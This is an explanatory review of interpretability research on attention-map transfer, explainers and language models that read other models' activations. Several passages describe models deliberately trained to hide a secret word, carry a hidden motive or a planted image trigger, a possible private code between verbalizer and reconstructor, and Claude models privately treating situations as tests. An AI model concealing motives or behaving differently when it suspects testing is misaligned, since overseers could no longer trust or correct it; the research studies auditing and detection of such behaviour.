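Ponnock measured how closely a student's maps resemble its teacher's after training, and whether the student also acquires the robustness that comes with fine-tuning. The students were small vision transformers that learned 100 of ImageNet's categories, and the teacher was a masked autoencoder with the same architecture. The study defines effective robustness as accuracy on unusual pictures (such as drawings, sculptures and especially difficult photographs) divided by accuracy on ordinary ones. The table gives the average distance between maps and the range of the other results over three seeds.

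| Training | Distance from the teacher's maps | Accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, stopped early | 0.017 nats | 82.5–88.0% | 0.437–0.478 |
| Distillation, full schedule | – | 87.9–88.5% | 0.485–0.490 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.65 nats | 89.0–89.3% | 0.491–0.496 |
| From scratch | 2.15 nats | 84.6–85.0% | 0.417–0.420 |

The distilled students' maps were almost the same as the teacher's, with no layer in any run more than 0.042 nats away. The fine-tuned networks started with the teacher's weights, but their maps ended up 97 times as far from the teacher's as the distilled students' maps did. This is about as far away as the distilled students' maps were before training, when their weights were random (1.67 nats). The fine-tuned networks were still the most accurate in the study, so a network does not need to keep the teacher's maps to perform well.

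Robustness took longer to develop. A rule that stopped training when accuracy levelled off ended the distillation runs at epochs 145, 220 and 290, when the students were 0.058, 0.032 and 0.018 less robust than the fine-tuned networks. After the full 300 epochs, the differences were only 0.004, 0.001 and 0.011. In the run that Ponnock followed most closely, the similarity between different tokens' attention, one measure of the maps' structure, had settled by epoch 24, so the later gain in robustness must have come mainly from other parts of the network. Too little training could also explain some of the shortfall in robustness that Li and colleagues reported for distilled students, but nobody has repeated their larger experiment with longer training.

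The distilled students did not match the fine-tuned networks on every robustness test. Fine-tuned networks scored 2.5 to 3.8 points higher on the set of especially difficult photographs. On artificially corrupted pictures, the one fine-tuned network tested scored 0.755, the one network trained from scratch scored 0.722, and the fully trained distilled students scored 0.707 to 0.712, so the teacher's maps gave no visible advantage on this test.

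To test whether the structure of the maps affects robustness, Ponnock added a penalty during distillation that made the attention of different tokens less alike. The strongest penalty reduced this similarity by half the difference between distilled and fine-tuned networks. Average robustness at equal accuracy changed by less than one point at every penalty strength. But with three seeds, the margins of error ranged from 2.6 to 7.7 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The penalty also changed the maps very little overall, leaving them only 0.0135 nats from the teacher's even at its strongest.

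Ponnock concludes that the differences in robustness probably lie in the networks' features, and that attention overlays show "where a model looks, not what it knows". But the comparison with training from scratch suggests that the maps matter for robustness. The students and the networks trained from scratch both began with random weights and followed the same 300-epoch schedule, and differed mainly in that the students had a loss for matching the teacher's maps. With that loss, effective robustness on natural pictures rose from about 0.42 to 0.49. The maps probably helped indirectly, by leading the students to learn better features of their own.

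### Using a map is not judging it

Attention transfer trains a student to copy whatever maps it is given, including harmful ones. Students trained on maps from an untrained teacher or from DINOv2 lost accuracy, but they had no output that could identify the maps as unsuitable. The Princeton receivers only judged maps, and nobody tested whether the same maps could also help them sort photographs.

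Researchers could test whether schema networks' maps are also more useful by distilling them into one group of students, distilling control networks' maps into an identical group, and comparing how much each group gains. If receivers that judge maps did better with schema networks' maps but the students did not, that would strengthen the suspicion that the receivers had been detecting a pattern of zeros.

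The failures Qin and colleagues found are direct evidence that a map's usefulness depends on the student's architecture. The same DINOv2 teacher lowered one student's accuracy and raised another's, though the two designs differed in only one component. Both students were vision transformers, so results from one vision transformer may not hold for another, let alone for a different kind of network. Researchers can't easily use attention transfer to find out how far the problem extends, because the student must have its own attention maps for the teacher's to replace or shape.

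The implications for the Princeton result are less clear. Schema receivers had a clear advantage only with schema senders, which would fit a benefit from matching architectures. But in attention transfer the maps control how information moves through the student, whereas the Princeton receivers processed them like photographs. A missing component could therefore ruin attention transfer without affecting a receiver that only views the maps. The failures are a good reason to test receivers with other architectures, but we can't predict from them how those receivers would do.

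### An explainer applied to another vision transformer

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of transfer in *Learn to Rank*. They trained an explainer, a network that takes a picture and a category and produces a heatmap of the pixels that matter most to a particular classifier. The explainer never gets the classifier's attention maps or other internals as input, so moving it to a new classifier doesn't require a step like the head mapping between the two LLaMA models. It learns about the classifier only during training, from how the classifier's output changes when parts of a picture are removed.

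Two tests measure the quality of a heatmap. In the deletion test, the researchers remove pixels from the picture, starting with the most important, and the classifier's confidence in the category should fall quickly. In the insertion test, they add pixels to a blank picture in the same order, and the confidence should rise quickly. The score is the average confidence during insertion minus the average during deletion. The two classifiers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, are vision transformers that cut pictures into patches of 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels.

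| Explainer trained on | Applied to | Score | Score after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 | 0.715 | – |
| ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | 0.650 | 0.739 |
| ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 | 0.723 | – |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | 0.683 | 0.737 |

The explainers lost 9.1% and 5.5% of their score when they moved to the other classifier. Heatmaps from MDA, a method that searches for the best heatmap for each picture and classifier separately, lost 24.2% and 13.6% in the same test. The refined scores come from three further training steps on each test picture, guided by the new classifier. They show that an explainer adapts quickly, but not that it transfers unchanged. Refinement also helps an explainer that stays with its original classifier, raising the score for ViT-B/16 to 0.756 on what appears to be the same set of pictures.

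An explainer could transfer well simply because it has learned where objects are. The test included only pictures that the classifiers had identified correctly, and Schinagl and colleagues expect accurate classifiers to rely on similar parts of an object. A heatmap that highlights the dog in a photograph of a dog will probably suit both classifiers. Pictures that the two classifiers label differently would be a harder test, because a good explainer would have to produce different heatmaps for the same photograph.

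In another experiment, the team further trained a copy of ViT-B/16 on pictures in which every photograph of sunglasses also contained a small white circle. The copy's accuracy on such pictures rose to 100%. An explainer trained on the original classifier highlighted the usual features of sunglasses but missed the circle. Its heatmaps shifted to the circle only during refinement, when it got feedback from the altered classifier.

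## Language models trained to describe another model's activations

Most of the receivers described so far took attention maps and returned a label or a score. A language model can do more, because it can answer questions about another model's internals in ordinary sentences. The language models in this section receive activations (the tokens' vectors at a given layer) rather than attention maps, so their success is not evidence that attention maps are readable. But they are the most developed attempts to have one network report on another's internals, and researchers have examined closely whether the reports come from those internals at all.

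### How a receiver gets an activation

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, uses ordinary supervised training to teach a model to read activations. In the procedure that *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes, a commercial language model first writes a control prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about it. The sender processes the prompt while the researchers record its activations at one layer. They then give the receiver the activations and a question, and train it to answer correctly. An older method, Patchscopes, inserts activations into a model without this training, so the model has to process a kind of input it was never trained on.

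Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended LatentQA to questions of many kinds. Suppose they want to ask about three activations from layer 18 of the sender. The prompt for the receiver, which they call an oracle, gives the layer number, then three question marks as placeholders, then the question. The oracle processes this text normally through its first two layers. At each placeholder, the researchers then add the sender's activation v to the oracle's own vector h:

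h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so an activation v of (0, 20) shrinks to (0, 5) before it is added to h, and the result is (3, 9). This way, activations from any layer are added at a suitable strength. The rescaling also discards the length of v, so the oracle gets only its direction.

The oracles trained on about a million examples of three types. The first type came from the LatentQA dataset. In some of these examples, the oracle had to work out the sender's instructions using only activations from the user's message and the reply. The second type consisted of seven existing classification tasks rewritten as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, the oracle got activations from 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. This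 type needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, oracles did best when trained on all three types.

Training took only 10 hours on one graphics processor for a model with eight billion parameters. Each oracle started as a copy of the model whose activations it was trained on. The researchers applied it only to that model or to further-trained versions of it, so every test involved two closely related models.

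### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

LatentQA needs correct answers to train on, and for most activations nobody knows what a correct description would be. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem by scoring a description on whether another model can rebuild the activation from it. A summary by their company, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explains the procedure, which starts with three copies of the same language model:

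1. The first copy is the sender. Its weights stay frozen, and it produces an activation h.
2. The second copy, the verbalizer, gets h and writes a description in words.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, gets only the description and produces a new vector ĥ.
4. The more closely ĥ resembles h, the higher the score, and training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor together to raise it.

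A description can score well without being true, as long as it lets the reconstructor rebuild the activation. Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could start using some phrases as a private code. The verbalizer could also score well by repeating the sender's input word for word, because the reconstructor started as a copy of the sender and would have nearly everything it needs to compute the same activation from the same text.

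Anthropic reports that the descriptions became more informative during training but can still be wrong. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Researchers can check such a claim against the text, but they have no similar check for a claim about the sender's reasoning. They therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods. Producing the descriptions also takes a lot of compute, since the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for each activation.

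In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a rhyming couplet, and the descriptions mention "rabbit" before the model writes the word. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model plans its rhymes. However, another capable language model might predict the same rhyme from the first line alone.

### What a receiver can answer without the activations

A receiver can answer correctly about the sender for at least two uninteresting reasons: it may recover the sender's input from the activations and answer as if it had read the text, or it may answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested for both in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025; earlier titled *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*). They call information privileged if it is available from a model's internals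 but not from prompting the model.

The first test used questions from earlier evaluations of these methods, such as which currency a country uses. The sender processed a text that mentioned the country, and the receiver had to name the currency. For comparison, an ordinary copy of the same model got the text and the question but no activations. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of question.

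| What answers the question | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, with activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LatentQA receiver, with activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary model, with the text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the ordinary model, so the questions can't show that a receiver learned anything about the sender beyond its input. Patchscopes even had an advantage in the scoring because it produced one answer for each layer where the researchers inserted the activation, and they counted a question as correct if any of these answers was right.

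To find out whether a receiver could recover the input, the team trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. An ordinary Llama model then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. It averaged 0.64, compared with 0.61 for a LatentQA receiver given activations from the same layer. LatentQA receivers could therefore have scored just as well by reconstructing the text, though this result doesn't prove that they do.

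The next test required knowledge that only the sender had. The team invented people with attributes such as a home country and a favourite food, trained the sender on their biographies, and asked the receiver about them. In one version the attributes fitted common associations with the person's name. In another the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third both the people and the attributes were pure fantasy. The averages over six attributes, calculated from the published scores, were:

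| Facts the sender had learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For home countries, the LatentQA receiver's score fell from 0.72 to 0.03 when the facts were shuffled and no longer fitted the names. Even when the sender had learned the shuffled facts and never the original ones, the receivers' answers matched the original facts more often, so they were evidently inferred from the names. Patchscopes probably kept some of its score because it had many attempts at questions with few plausible answers, such as favourite sports.

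The zeros for fantasy facts are less conclusive. A receiver might detect that an activation represents a particular food but be unable to produce an invented name that was not in its training data. The team therefore trained a receiver on the fantasy biographies as well, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute. Its average rose to 0.24, about the same as a linear probe's (0.25). They then kept a receiver trained on the biographies but replaced the sender with a model that was not, and the receiver did no worse, scoring 0.27. Guessing among ten answers would give about 0.10, so some of both scores could be luck.

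The experiments used models with eight billion parameters and mostly short factual questions, so larger receivers with broader training might do better. The researchers also suggest testing the receiver on inputs that it and the sender would answer differently. If the receiver changed its answer to match the sender's when given the sender's activations, it would probably be using them.

### Secrets that are not in the prompt

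Karvonen and colleagues chose tests in which the sender had learned something that its prompt didn't reveal. In the Taboo test, they used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. They recorded activations on prompts that asked for the secret word, then asked the oracle the same question. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best existing method of examining the model's internals.

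Recovering the prompt would not have revealed the word, so this is better evidence than the currency questions. The oracle could still have named some words because they are typical of guessing games. Researchers could measure this by giving the oracle activations from the ordinary Gemma model and counting how often it names one of the 20 words.

In another, less conclusive test, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters received a hidden instruction in base64, a code that writes text as letters, digits and a few other symbols. The oracle identified the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best existing method that used the model's internals. The Llama model decoded the instruction from the prompt, so an oracle that accurately recovered the string might be able to do the same, although Karvonen and colleagues write that none of their secrets can be recovered from the prompt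 alone.

A simple trick that needs no access to a model's internals was sometimes as effective as an oracle. In earlier work on the secret-keeping models, each model continued an unfinished user message that began with words like "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat the best such method on two of the three secret-keeping tests.

In the fourth test, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give bad advice on topics such as finance. They ran the original and altered models on the same prompt and gave the oracle the difference between their activations, which removed much of the prompt's influence. The oracle identified the kind of training about as well as existing methods, even when the prompts were harmless. They also report that oracles can recover biographical facts that a model learned in further training. The LatentQA receivers in the privileged-information study mostly failed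 at this kind of task. The oracles' more varied training might explain the difference.

Despite the team's results, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still names recovered text as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate, since an oracle could match an ideal oracle's score just by reconstructing the surrounding text. It also finds faults in the LatentQA dataset and in the task of predicting neighbouring tokens. The proposed improvements include better training conversations, text written by the sender, activations from several layers at once, and stronger insertion. These only partly solve the problems. According to the paper, the largest gains will probably come from a better training task that needs no labels.

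Anthropic tested its autoencoders in an auditing game. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, which produced dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An auditor had to find the single motive behind them. Earlier tools had helped auditors win by leading them to the training data responsible, but this time the auditor had no access to that data. It found the motive in 12 to 15% of trials with the autoencoders' descriptions of the model's activations, and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

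The comparison controls well for what auditors could infer from the odd behaviours alone, because auditors without the descriptions could also study them. But it doesn't settle whether the motive came from the activations. In Anthropic's procedure, the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study. If that model was the altered Haiku, the verbalizer's own weights also contained the motive, so it might have mentioned the motive whatever activation it was given. The clue would be equally useful to an auditor either way. To find out where it came from, researchers could give the same verbalizer activations from the ordinary Haiku, or start the verbalizer from the ordinary Haiku and give it activations from the altered one.

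The descriptions also suggested that Claude models often treat a situation as a test without saying so in their output. Signs of this appeared 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions during coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but in less than 1% of real conversations. This difference may arise because benchmark problems look like tests. Giving a language model the same transcripts without the activations would show how much of the difference comes from the transcripts' wording.

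### Whether a model describes itself best

A receiver that is a copy of the sender has the same knowledge as the sender. This makes tests of activation reading harder to interpret, but it could make the receiver's answers more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to explain itself better than other models can learn to explain it.

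The main sender was Llama-3.1-8B. The explainers learned to describe features, which are directions in the sender's activations that each respond to a particular kind of text, such as names of cities. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, and the descriptions used for training came from a public database. When an explainer's vectors differed in size from the sender's, a learned linear projection converted each feature into the explainer's format.

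For 1,550 features kept out of training, GPT-4.1-mini judged how well each description matched the one in the database. The explainers also described full activations and differences between activations on two similar sentences, neither of which they had trained on. For these, another language model used the description to predict how strongly the vector would respond to each word of a text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses. All scores are out of 100.

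| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, projection trained in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, projection with a random start | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
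| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained itself better than Qwen3-8B explained it, by 5.9 points on new features and by more than a factor of two on full activations. But Llama-3.1-8B's predecessor, which has different weights, did equally well. Similarity to the model being explained therefore seems to matter more than being the same model. Li and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a plot in which explainers scored higher when their activations were more like those of the model being explained.

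The two versions of the 70-billion-parameter explainer provide a more direct control. They differed only in that, before one of them began to learn descriptions, the researchers trained its projection to make the sender's activations resemble the explainer's own on the same text. That version scored 33.8 on full activations, compared with 12.6 for the other. Part of the disadvantage of using a different model as the explainer therefore comes from the format of the vectors, and a better conversion can reduce it.

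Qwen did fairly well on the kind of vector it had trained on, but on full activations it did worse than an untrained Llama and worse than reusing the description of the most similar training feature. It also needed more data than Llama. With 0.8% of the training features, Qwen reached 35% of its final score on new features, while Llama reached 71% of its own.

The judge's ratings are fairly noisy. When Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had rated zero, they blamed the explainer for fewer than half. Most of the others resulted from poor descriptions in the database or mistakes by the judge. This noise probably lowers every explainer's score, but it shouldn't favour one model much over another.

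Two further tests used Qwen3-8B as the sender. In the first, the researchers took an activation from a sentence such as "Rome is the capital of" and inserted it while Qwen was completing "Paris is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. After training, Qwen was exactly right in 64.0% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 54.1%. In the second, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and asked the explainer what would happen without it. After training, Qwen was right in 83.4% of cases and Llama in 58.1%. Before training, Qwen scored only 5.0% on the first test and 8.9% on the second. Qwen did worse than Llama when Llama was the sender, so its advantage in these tests is not just due to being a better explainer in general.

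The hint test gave the explainer only text, not activations, so Qwen's 25-point lead must have come from its weights. A copy of Qwen tends to struggle with the same questions and be swayed by the same hints, so it can predict Qwen's behaviour without reading its activations. These two tests compared only Qwen and Llama. A close relative of Qwen might have done just as well, as Llama's predecessor did in the first test.

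Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues also tested a receiver from a different model family than the sender, which they believe was the first evaluation of its kind. They used LatentQA to train Ministral-8B on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, then asked it the currency questions and the five other kinds. It averaged 0.08, although a Llama receiver averaged more than 0.6 and Ministral could answer 68% of the questions from the text alone. Qwen's score of 70.3 on Llama's features shows that a model can describe features from another family. Qwen had a separate trained projection for each of the sender's layers, whereas Ministral had to learn from Llama's activations directly, which may explain much of the difference. The tasks and training data also differed, so only an experiment that gave Ministral a projection could confirm this explanation.

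### Cammarata's claim about single neurons

Researchers would need trained receivers less if they could understand a network's neurons directly. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued on 15 October 2026 that they mostly can. His essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes the common view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, a view he had helped to establish. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the essay at length. A neuron's positive and negative values can mean different things, so Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counts each side, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

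Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an early image classifier that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as a case of arbitrary mixing, but he now thinks it detects V-shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to pointed flames and foxes' faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. In a language model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words.

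A related check used AI tools to interpret neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of them in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI. Working with current AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Sampling error on 500 neurons is only about two percentage points, too small to explain the increase. The increase could come from better tools or from a looser standard for what counts as one meaning. thezvi warns against treating 1.7% and 90% as directly comparable.

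Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the essay's definition of a single meaning too loose, and several of its examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. Even a neuron with an obvious main function could have an unexpected effect in combination with others.

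Others were far more enthusiastic, and one OpenAI employee suggested people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, but the technical paper with the details is not out yet.

The dispute over definitions can be tested. A resourceful person with a capable AI tool might find a common theme in almost any collection of texts. To check for this, researchers could mix texts that activate two unrelated neurons, present them as if they all activated one neuron, and count how often the auditors still report one main job. They could also check whether each description helps predict the neuron's response to new texts, since a description vague enough to fit everything would help very little. Li, Guo and colleagues tested their explainers' descriptions this way,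 including on texts that activate the neuron only weakly.
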